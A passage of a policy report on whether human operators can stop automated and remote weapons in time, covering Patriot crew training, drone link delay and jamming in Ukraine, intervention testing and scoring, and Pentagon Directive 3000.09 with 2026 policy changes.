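Stop orders, by contrast, are well suited to drills. The words and controls are fixed, so practice should make crews faster at using them, as it makes drivers faster at braking. An instructor could name a track without warning and time the crew until the display confirmed the hold. Crews could also practise what to do when the first order fails or the track reappears under a new number. These drills would shorten the time spent acting and confirming, but crews would still need harder exercises to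 learn when to give the order.

### Crews who speak up, and how long they watch

In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings and colleagues report that the second pilot supported the first pilot's identification although he was unsure of it. This second opinion gave the first pilot unwarranted confidence.

Airlines try to prevent this with crew resource management, which trains crew members to use all the information and skills in the crew. Hawley and colleagues recommend something similar for missile crews, starting with competent individuals who then train together long enough to understand how their jobs depend on one another. A challenge takes time, so in a fast engagement it should be a short, agreed phrase that names the track and the doubt. In an exercise, the commander could make a deliberate mistake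 to test whether anyone objects.

Adding people doesn't guarantee that someone will speak up. In Australia in 1998, an air traffic controller and a supervisor noticed that two airliners would come too close to each other in 90 minutes, and marked the problem for later. As traffic grew, a third controller joined them and tried to work out what was happening. All three overlooked the conflict until one of the aircraft alerted them. A timed alert, set when the problem was first spotted, might have helped more than the extra controller did.

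Hawley and colleagues also point to organisations with unusually good safety records in dangerous work, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. These organisations treat small lapses as signs of a wider fault and let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank. By that standard, Gettysburg's repeated IFF failures would have been a reason to warn the whole strike group. In 2017, Hawley wrote that Patriot units were still not organisations of this kind.

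Operators can take shorter turns at the screen to stay within the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. If three operators rotate every 30 minutes through an eight-hour shift, each watches for an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes. But the shift then has 15 handovers, each to someone who has missed the previous hour. The incoming operator could sit beside the outgoing one for a few minutes before taking over, and the crew could avoid handovers when aircraft are due back.

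Where there aren't enough people to rotate, periods of manual control, like those in the engine-gauge experiment, can make the watch more active. Cowen and Williams also suggest simulated events. Simulated tracks on a live weapon would need a safeguard to stop the crew or the computer from firing at them.

### What the Army changed after 2003

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot is sometimes wrong. The Army increased oversight of decisions to engage and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors also encouraged trainees to question the system's labels and taught them how to check whether a label was right.

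These changes improve how crews decide, but Hawley says the Army did not substantially lengthen training in its schools or units. It mostly added material to old courses instead of adopting the new approaches that he and others had recommended. Routine personnel moves still interrupted crews' experience. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut its crews' experience and training, and in 2017 it still hadn't fully corrected this.

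Hawley's strongest evidence comes from tests of Patriot software upgrades, in which incidents like those of 2003 still occurred. They were most common when events departed from the script and operators faced something they hadn't trained for. We would expect this if crews had learned particular cases without gaining a deeper understanding. But Hawley doesn't say how many incidents occurred, so we can't tell whether they had become rarer.

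The operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged more than two years of experience, the time Hawley and colleagues cite for basic expertise, but years in a unit don't measure how much coached practice an operator has had. Hawley and colleagues suggest copying Army aviation, where warrant officers specialise in flying for their whole careers while other officers move on to staff jobs and command.

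### Training against better design

In 2006, Hawley and colleagues believed that most crews could learn to handle unreliable automation, but expected that most would not. They cited short training, poor training and weak motivation, all of which an army could in principle correct. By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

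His two main reasons were that no course will remove the limits on vigilance and that simulators are worst at preparing people for extreme situations, where skilled people are needed most. He concluded that mistakes like those of 2003 would always be possible.

Cowen and Williams emphasize design, arguing that no amount of training can make up for confusing displays. Hawley and colleagues had argued that technology can amplify expertise but can't replace it. The change-log trial offers some support for both views. People with the log missed nothing after only 15 minutes of guided practice, so a good display can greatly help operators notice changes and rebuild situation awareness. But the log only showed what had changed, and a missile crew would still have to judge what the change meant.

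The evidence is also stronger for better design than for longer training. St. John and Mercado compared displays and measured the results, whereas the case for longer training rests mainly on expert judgement and the practice of other organisations. It would therefore make sense to improve the displays first and not to count on longer training to save a particular number of seconds. Neither remedy will be enough if the time allowed for a veto is too short even for an alert expert.

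Hawley sets three conditions for using highly automated air defence: users must accept that the system can be wrong, crews must be expert, and developers must be able to change the design as they learn. Changing the design is difficult under normal Pentagon procurement, because most serious testing happens when the system is nearly finished and there is rarely time or money to redesign it. There are few firm rules for dividing work between people and automation, so he wants designers to test prototypes with expert operators much earlier. Few such operators will be available if an army reassigns people before they become experts.

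## Remote weapons and delayed or lost communication links

Better displays and training shorten only the delay at the console. When the weapon is far away, the picture reaches the operator late, and the operator's order reaches the weapon late. A Patriot crew sits close to its launchers and hardly notices either delay. An operator flying an armed drone from several kilometres away has to allow for both, and may lose contact in the last seconds of an attack.

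Drone pilots in Ukraine work with signal delays of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS that drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A vehicle driving at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 metres in that time.

### Whether a stop order arrives in time

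The last abort point is the place beyond which the weapon can no longer turn away from its target. A stop order works only if:

Video delay + operator time + command delay ≤ time to the last abort point

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle while its operator looks for a target. Suppose, with invented figures, that one is diving at a truck at 50 m/s. When it is 1,000 metres away, a bus pulls up beside the truck. The munition needs 150 metres to turn away, so it will pass the last abort point in 17 seconds. Like the alert operator in the earlier example, its operator is already watching closely and takes 10 seconds to send an order.

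| Delay in each direction | Order reaches the munition after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 7 s to spare |
| 1.5 s | 13 s | 4 s to spare |
| 3 s | 16 s | 1 s to spare |
| 4 s | 18 s | 1 s too late |

The screen also makes the munition look farther from the truck than it is. To allow for this, the display should mark the last useful moment at a greater distance:

Abort distance on the screen = real abort distance + speed × (video delay + command delay)

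With 3 seconds of delay each way, the operator must act by the time the screen shows 150 + 50 × 6 = 450 metres. An operator who waited until it showed 200 metres would be 5 seconds too late.

The operator would also have no time for a second attempt. In the 3-second case, the munition receives the order after 16 seconds, but the operator can't see it turn until at least 19. By then, if the order had failed, the munition would already have passed the abort point.

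Jamming can bring the deadline forward. CSIS reports that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres. If the truck carried a jammer with a 300-metre range, the order would have to arrive within 14 seconds. With a 3-second delay each way, the order would arrive 2 seconds late. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and are more likely to do so as a drone descends.

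### Why distant operators give goals

Delay makes steering difficult because the operator can't see the effect of one correction before making the next. A pilot who sees a drone drifting left may steer right, see no change for several seconds, and steer right again. Both corrections then take effect, and the drone swings too far.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) measured how delay affected performance in a simulated search. Twenty-one people each guided 40 robots around a 100-metre square containing 40 hidden targets. Each person searched once without delay, once with a 10-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be.

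| Condition | Targets found | Ground covered in the richest areas |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 1.47 m² per second |
| 10 s delay each way | 16.71 | 0.98 m² per second |
| Same delay, predictive display | 18.86 | 1.24 m² per second |

The delay cut the number of targets found by 16% and coverage by a third. With the predictive display, neither measure differed significantly from the session without delay, but a study of 21 people is too small to show that the display removed the problem completely.

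The robots' positions were easy to predict because they moved at a constant half a metre per second, so the display had to predict only 10 metres ahead. A munition flying at 50 m/s covers 300 metres during a 6-second round trip. A predictive display could show where the munition will be by then, but not that a bus is about to pull up.

These participants gave the whole group a direction and let each robot work out its own movements. The same delay would probably cause more trouble for someone steering one fast drone by hand. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, say that manual control may be impossible when the delay is too long compared with how quickly the vehicle responds.

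Sheridan's solution for spacecraft was to give the distant machine a goal. "Follow that truck" is still a useful instruction three seconds later, while "turn five degrees left" may not be. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reports that giving goals also leaves the operator more attention for other tasks. But the operator depends on the onboard guidance and, if the link carries little data, has only the limited view of the scene that Draper and colleagues call a "keyhole".

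Control of a remote weapon may also pass from one station to another during a mission. Draper and colleagues describe this handover as one of the riskiest phases of operating unmanned vehicles. They want the incoming operator to understand the situation at least as well as the outgoing one before taking over. For an armed drone, the operators at both stations need to know which station can stop it at each moment. Otherwise, one of them may send an order from a station that no longer has control.

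### What a weapon can do when its link fails

Someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

| Behaviour | Reason to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It may regain the signal, and the force may recover the weapon | The enemy can drive it back repeatedly or follow it to the launch site |
| Loiter | The operator has time to restore the link | It runs out of power and comes down armed in a place nobody chose |
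| Hold course | It may come out beyond the jamming | It flies over people or friendly forces whom nobody can see |
| Abandon the attack | Nobody dies in an attack that the operator can't stop | A cheap jammer protects any target, and the warhead still has to come down somewhere |
| Continue against the chosen target | Jamming no longer protects the target | Nobody can stop it if the scene changes or the guidance slips |

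The enemy can exploit each behaviour. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit jams Russian drones that turn back when they lose their signal. The unit switches the jammer off when a drone retreats and on when it advances, and can keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also sent false commands telling drones to reconnect to their operators. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

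An enemy who can imitate a stop order can disarm the weapon. The weapon needs a way to check who sent the order, but the check mustn't be so slow or fragile that it rejects a genuine order.

Some Ukrainian drones can hold their course through jamming. CSIS describes a guidance kit called VGI-9 with a "cruise control" mode that keeps the drone's height, speed and direction constant until it leaves the jammed area. This is less dangerous than continuing an attack, because the pilot still has to find and confirm a target afterwards.

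A weapon that continues against a chosen target after losing its link is like one in veto mode whose operator cannot veto the attack. A designer could instead make the weapon abandon its attack unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. That would preserve the operator's control, but the portable jammers that CSIS describes would then defeat every attack on the equipment they protect.

A possible compromise is to let the weapon's permission to attack expire a set time after it loses contact. Suppose that in any second there is a 0.1% chance that a civilian comes close enough to the target to be hurt. If the link fails 20 seconds before impact, the chance that a civilian does so without the operator seeing is about 2%. If it fails two minutes before impact, the chance is about 11%. The weapon could continue for 20 seconds after losing contact and abandon the attack if it needed longer,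 although the right limit would depend on how busy the area was.

Draper and colleagues cite a rule that would let an aircraft continue its mission when communications are poor but use force only if a human operator authorises it. The rule doesn't specify whether authorisation given before the link failed still counts. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, covered in the next section, also has a provision on lost communications.

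An operator can recall a loitering munition, cancelling its attack and sending it back to circle or land, only while it can receive the order. With VGI-9, a pilot who still has a link after locking on can make small adjustments to the flight path. These might be enough to avoid hitting a bus, but the guidance could steer back towards the target, so a reliable recall needs a separate command that cancels the lock.

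A recalled munition also needs somewhere to go. One with a range of 200 km that has already flown 150 km can't return to its launch site, even if it can land. The operator needs to know which open ground it can reach, preferably before the attack begins.

### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Jamming and the danger to pilots have encouraged Ukraine to let onboard software fly the last part of an attack. The signals that control a drone can reveal where its pilot is. Forces News reports that Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, intercepts these signals and hunts down the operators. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week. The article doesn't name the brigade, and one unit's losses in one week are weak evidence of losses elsewhere.

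Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take drone operators off the battlefield and let them work from anywhere in the country. That would protect them, but a longer link would probably add delay and more places where the signal could fail.

A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a pilot hand control of a drone to its software in a test. The drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, carried no explosive. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the controls and the drone flew to the car. The company's software controls the drone for the last 500 metres, which would take 20 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 m/s.

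An account in the AI Incident Database describes a similar handover in combat. A Bumblebee drone was diving at a building in Borysivka when it lost contact with its two Ukrainian operators. It continued without them and hit an outside wall, and a second drone filmed the explosion. Nobody could tell whether any Russian soldiers were hurt. People had chosen the building and started the attack, but they could no longer cancel it.

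Russia uses similar guidance. The Kyiv Independent reports that when jamming cuts the link, some Geran drones can fly on to a target the pilot has already chosen.

The number of weapons that work this way is harder to establish. CSIS says Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In Breaking Defense (2025), the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. That September, The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, predicted that most frontline drones would have similar guidance within six to nine months, according to *The Fourth Law* in Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Bondar's figure is an estimate of a goal and Azhnyuk's is a sales forecast, so neither establishes how many AI-guided drones military units received.

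Reports from 2026 suggest that the technology spread. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that it reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew the drones by hand until the software took over near the target.

The Hornet is an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km. It can reportedly identify targets itself, but its exact role is very difficult to know, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used that many in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Rozouvan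 also quotes a Russian security source who said that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia follow preset routes and that some remain under active control. A drone on a preset route may not be choosing its own target, so these accounts don't show how often a Hornet attacks something that no person has selected.

The Fourth Law says people select the targets for its drones. NPR's test was consistent with that but couldn't show what the software would do if a unit used it differently. Azhnyuk told NPR that this kind of software can choose a target, which suggests that the limit comes from the product's design and the unit's rules more than from the technology.

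CSIS says onboard guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, raising the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those ranges imply that a strike is 3.5 to 8 times as likely to succeed. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the guidance, so it would help them less. The figures come largely from interviews, not from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets.

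A strike can also count as a success even if it hits the wrong target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If the software makes that kind of error after the link fails, the operator's choice of target no longer determines what the weapon hits.

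With onboard guidance, the operator has to make the last useful decision earlier. A pilot flying by hand can keep watching the target and turn away late, as long as the video feed lasts, but one who locks on from 500 metres or more has to judge a smaller image and then trust that nothing will change.

Connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre also avoids jamming. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies expanded their use of fibre-optic drones when they had problems with AI guidance in 2024 and early 2025. The pilot keeps the drone's view and can stop the attack until impact, unless the fibre breaks or snags, but the fibre's length limits how far the drone can fly.

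Azhnyuk argues that Ukraine can't refuse to use AI in its decisions if Russia's systems decide in microseconds and people take minutes or longer. His argument is strongest for interceptors. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each one, because a mass attack may leave too little time. An operator attacking a truck on a road is rarely so short of time. There, the operator usually loses control because the link fails, so a fibre-optic cable or a better radio could return the decision to the operator.

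### New orders to a group of drones

When an operator sends a new direction to a group of drones that coordinate with one another, the group may take time to settle. A second order sent before it settles can worsen its performance. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence." It differs from the neglect time in the fan-out formula because the group may perform better after being left alone.

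In the simulation by Walker and colleagues, each robot misjudged the ordered direction by a random amount. Every two seconds, it changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. Suppose four drones receive an order to fly north, and their errors are 20 degrees right, 10 left, 30 right and 20 left. If all four can sense one another, they settle on a shared heading 5 degrees right of north. A new order brings back the individual errors, and the group has to settle again.

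Participants sent about 28 heading commands without delay and 18 with it, because they waited to see what each command did. Waiting kept the robots better connected, but participants still found fewer targets than they did without the delay.

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, whose behaviour follows relatively simple equations, and gave a method for calculating the best moment to send a command. They warned that people have a limited ability to judge that moment. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues reported that people learned to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing how far the swarm had settled could help them.

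An order to stop firing should go out at once, because each drone can stop without coordinating with the others. Waiting helps only when the drones need time to settle on a common heading or formation. Walker's simulation had a separate stop command that turned off the robots' motors. If the target were friendly, waiting would also get people killed. If five drones each fired every 4 seconds, an 8-second pause to let the group settle would allow ten more shots.

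Turning off the motors would make flying drones fall, so the order to stop firing has to work separately from any order about movement. The operator can stop the shooting immediately, let the drones settle, and then order them back. If messages pass from one drone to the next, some drones may receive the stop order late or not at all, so the operator should repeat it until every drone has reported that its weapon is off. Any drone that doesn't answer will follow the lost-link behaviour chosen before launch.

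## Testing whether operators can intervene, and what the rules require

A crew that knows a test is coming will usually find the stop control in time. That shows the control works, but intervening is harder on an ordinary watch because nobody warns the crew that the next label will be wrong. A realistic test has to keep the crew equally unprepared and count the times the crew did nothing.

### A test built around an ordinary watch

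The test should use a simulator, or a real weapon whose launchers are physically disconnected so that a test track can't cause a launch.

1. Work out the available time for each test engagement, and set the pass mark before the first session.
2. Draw crews at random from the duty roster, with their usual numbers and their usual other tasks.
3. Begin each session with a long quiet period, and vary its length.
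4. Insert machine errors without warning, among many more engagements in which the machine is right.
5. Degrade the data in some sessions, for example by cutting IFF, a data link or the radio to headquarters.
6. Record when the first sign of the error appeared, when the stop order went out, when it took effect and when the crew confirmed it.
7. Score every engagement, including those in which the crew did nothing.
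8. Repeat the test after any significant change to the software, displays, crew size or mission.

Crews should be selected at random, because a developer's own experts or a unit's best crew would show only the best performance the weapon allows. The quiet period should often be longer than the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. Some sessions should contain no error, or crews will learn to wait for one.

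Testers shouldn't always tell the crew when they degrade the data. The watch on Gettysburg didn't know that its IFF had failed, so a test that announced the fault would remove the main difficulty. In a few sessions, testers should also make the first stop order fail, to see whether the crew notices in time to try something else.

### Scoring late, missed and wrongful stops

| Result | What the crew did |
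|---|---|
| Timely stop | Stopped a wrong engagement before the deadline |
| Late stop | Stopped a wrong engagement after the deadline |
| Missed stop | Let a wrong engagement continue |
| Wrongful stop | Stopped an engagement in which the machine was right |

A crew that puts the wrong track on hold may fail to protect a friendly aircraft and also stop a shot at a real missile.

In a hypothetical test with 60 machine errors and 540 correct engagements, crews stop 48 of the errors in time, stop 5 too late and miss 7. They fail to prevent 12 of the 60 wrong shots, or 20%. Their average stopping time could still be a respectable 19 seconds, because the average excludes the 7 errors they missed.

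The same crews also stop 27 of the 540 correct engagements, or 5%. Even this low rate matters in service, where machine errors are much rarer than in the test. If 1 engagement in 100 is wrong, then in 1,000 engagements these crews would prevent 8 of the 10 wrong shots and interrupt about 50 correct ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and on whether the crew can lift a wrongful stop before the threat gets through. Testers should therefore record how long each wrongful stop lasts.

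Tests need to score both missed stops and wrongful stops, because a crew could avoid missed stops by stopping everything, or avoid wrongful stops by never intervening.

### Why the average misleads

Response times usually have a long tail, as the car experiments showed, and are often described with a log-normal distribution. This assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so slow responses can lie much further from the median than fast ones.

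Take the 40 seconds that the slower missile left in the earlier worked example, and suppose that crews need a median of 20 seconds, with a log-normal spread of 0.5. About two thirds of responses then fall between 12 and 33 seconds. The share that comes too late is:

Late share = 1 − Φ[ln(available time ÷ median time) ÷ spread]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With these figures, ln(40 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.5 is about 1.39, and roughly 8% of the curve lies above that point. About one response in 12 is therefore late, even though the median response takes only half the available time.

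| Spread | Median | Average | 95th percentile | Late after 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 s | 21 s | 33 s | 1% |
| 0.5 | 20 s | 23 s | 46 s | 8% |
| 0.7 | 20 s | 26 s | 63 s | 16% |

The average response time rises by only 5 seconds from the top row to the bottom, but the share of late responses rises from 1% to 16%. A buyer who compared two displays by their averages could easily miss the increase in late responses. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses fall, is more useful because the buyer can compare it directly with the available time.

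To bring the late share down to 5% with a spread of 0.5, the designer would have to cut the median to under 18 seconds or add 6 seconds to the available time. Training that helped only the slowest crews might also work, even if it barely changed the median.

### How many trials are enough

A few successful trials are little evidence that crews can intervene in time. If crews are late 5% of the time, counting missed stops as late, there is still a 60% chance that none will be late in ten trials. To show with 95% confidence that the late rate is below 5%, a force needs 59 independent trials with none late, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05.

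Even a crew that is late only 1% of the time would fail this test on about 45% of attempts. The force could instead plan from the start for 93 trials and allow one late response, or 124 trials and allow two. It can't extend the test after seeing a failure, because that would give a poor arrangement extra chances to pass. Showing a late rate below 1% would take 299 trials with none late.

It matters that the trials are independent. Suppose that one crew in ten is always late, perhaps because it learned the wrong procedure. If testers draw six crews and run ten trials with each, there is a 53% chance that their sample will include no late crew. They would then record 60 perfect trials, although 10% of real engagements would go wrong. With one trial for each of 59 crews, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 0.2%.

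Few forces have 59 crews for one weapon. A smaller force can test every crew it has and report the results crew by crew. Those results show how the tested crews perform but are weaker evidence about their replacements. The errors used in the trials also have to vary, because 59 trials with the same mislabelled jet wouldn't show how crews handle a false track or a failed data link.

With one error in each four-hour watch, collecting 59 results would take at least 236 hours of watchkeeping. Including several errors in each watch would reduce the hours needed, but it would also remove the long quiet periods that make the task hard.

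### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have had to decide when a plant may rely on a person to act in time. After a fire in 1975 damaged the cables of duplicate safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to separate such systems with distance or fire barriers. Inspectors later found that some plants were instead relying on staff to operate equipment by hand during a fire, without the commission's approval. The commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) is a guide for the officials who judge such arrangements.

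The guide compares the time available, from the first cue to the harm, with the time required to work out what is wrong, fetch tools, reach the equipment, act, and check that the action worked.

It also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A missile crew that stops one staged error has shown only that stopping it is feasible.

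To show reliability, a plant needs spare time to cover three kinds of uncertainty. The fire may spread faster than expected, a real fire may bring problems that a drill can't reproduce, and people perform differently. A missile crew faces similar uncertainties. The radar may detect the threat late, a simulator can't make the crew fear for its life, and some operators are slower than others.

The commission wants at least one randomly selected crew to demonstrate the action before a plant relies on it, and wants complex actions demonstrated periodically. The people assigned to the action shouldn't have firefighting or control-room duties at the same time. If the crew fails, the plant must change the action or protect the equipment another way. For a weapon, that would mean a simpler way to stop it, a longer wait before firing, or tighter preset limits.

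Some responses can be late even when the margin is comfortable. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a margin based on the total time window, the delay before the cue, the median response time and the time needed to work the controls. If a crew had 40 seconds after the cue and typically needed 20 seconds in total to respond and work the controls, half the time would be spare, but 8% of responses would be late with the spread used above. Nuclear analysts therefore also use simulator exercises to estimate how likely a crew is to have missed the problem after a given time.

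The guide's time scales are less useful for missile crews. It treats "tens of minutes, at most" as relatively short, and warns that a pass-or-fail analysis may be impossible when a complex action has so little time. A missile crew may have tens of seconds. Testers can rarely add spare time to cover differences between crews, so they have to measure those differences by testing more crews.

The nuclear industry also has a standard that sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system must, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. The main American policy on autonomous weapons has no equivalent threshold.

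### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The current public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves, as well as "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

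| Subject | Requirement | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | How often crews reject a wrong target in time |
| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it, and it gives transparent feedback on status | Whether operators can name the mode and next target without warning |
| Deactivation | Operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off | Time from the decision to a confirmed stop |
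| Time and area | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else ends the engagement or gets more operator input | Whether it asks early enough for an answer |
| Supervised autonomous weapons | Operators can intervene before damage becomes unacceptable | Late and missed stops |

None of these requirements includes a number. A weapon that prompted its operator 2 seconds before its deadline could satisfy the wording on time and area, although almost no operator could give a considered answer in that time. The last row comes closest to a test of intervention, because it ties the operator's ability to stop the weapon to when harm occurs. But it is part of a definition, and the directive doesn't specify how often an operator must succeed.

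The vagueness is partly deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States argued that the right level of judgement changes with the setting. That is a good reason not to use one figure for every weapon, but the Pentagon could still set a pass mark for each weapon in each role.

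The directive covers testing more fully than the standards for passing. It calls for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and for more tests after software changes. These can include new tests when a change affects how the system moves between operating states, such as from standby to ready. In 2003, the move from standby to ready released the shot at the Navy jet.

Before the armed forces field certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interface, training and procedures have let people exercise judgement in demonstrations. The weapons that leave operators the least time to intervene often escape this review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, provided that they engage equipment and not people. The exemption appears to cover automatic Patriot fire at ballistic missiles. Exempt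 weapons must still meet the general rules on testing and interfaces. The exemption makes sense for urgent defence, but it removes an outside check from the engagements in which a veto is hardest to use.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can see little of how the process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through senior review under the 2012 directive. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons.

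### The missing rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it would not select and engage a target that no authorised operator had already chosen. For example, a drone that lost contact could continue towards the truck its operator had picked but couldn't switch to another one.

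The 2023 text has no such rule. It mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure, and it requires designers to keep failures unlikely and their consequences small.

The practical difference may be smaller than it looks. A drone designed to choose a new truck by itself would no longer count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definitions, so it would normally need senior approval. But officials could grant that approval, whereas the old rule was a design requirement.

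Neither version requires that someone be able to stop an attack on the original target after the link is lost. The rule on time and area helps a little, because a weapon that can't finish an engagement as intended must end it if it can't get more input. A force could use this rule to justify the expiring permission from the previous section, but it would have to decide for itself how many seconds the permission lasts.

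### Changes under way in 2026

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June 2026 that President Trump had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September.

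There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has reissued it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for the new command on 2 December without mentioning a new directive. The omission is weak evidence, because the article was about something else and the Pentagon could have changed the policy without announcing it.

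A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Commanders may do this in practice, but the directive's 2023 text doesn't require a human in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it allows such weapons after review.

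Congress has considered more detailed rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. The committee's text would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene in or end its actions. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, enough monitoring data for the people controlling the weapon, and records of how the weapon selected targets.

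Those records would make it possible to take some of this section's measurements on weapons in service. The bill would also create a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and the near misses that accident investigations leave out.

A designer who interprets the fail-safe requirement too simply could build a weapon that returns to manual control with 4 seconds left, too late for anyone to use it. A better fail-safe would warn the crew early or hold fire, except where holding fire is more dangerous than letting the weapon continue.

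The bill would require the weapons to allow appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS reported that it didn't specify what that judgement would involve. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. It had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

Other Pentagon policy is meant to increase speed. A memo signed in September 2026 tells the services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also tells commanders to treat delay as a risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

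Reusing a review is reasonable for hardware questions, such as whether a gun fires safely, but less so for whether operators can intervene in time, which depends on the crew's training, other duties and local air traffic. The September memo partly reflects this difference, since under it a delivery isn't a success until operators can use the system lawfully and safely. A service could accept another service's hardware tests and still time its own crews.

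It is also uncertain how well the Pentagon monitors AI projects after they enter service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which Congress's audit office questioned officials on ten projects, including weapons. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten were a small share of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't establish how common the problem is. But without monitoring, nobody may notice when a change to the software or the crew's job makes the tests done before fielding out of date.

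International rules are even less detailed. Just Security reports that a United Nations policy paper called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but states were still discussing draft text and definitions in 2025.

### A five-second minimum

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement.

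The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles and ships when there is no urgent need to fire. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming rockets, mortar rounds and other munitions. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it, or set a longer wait.

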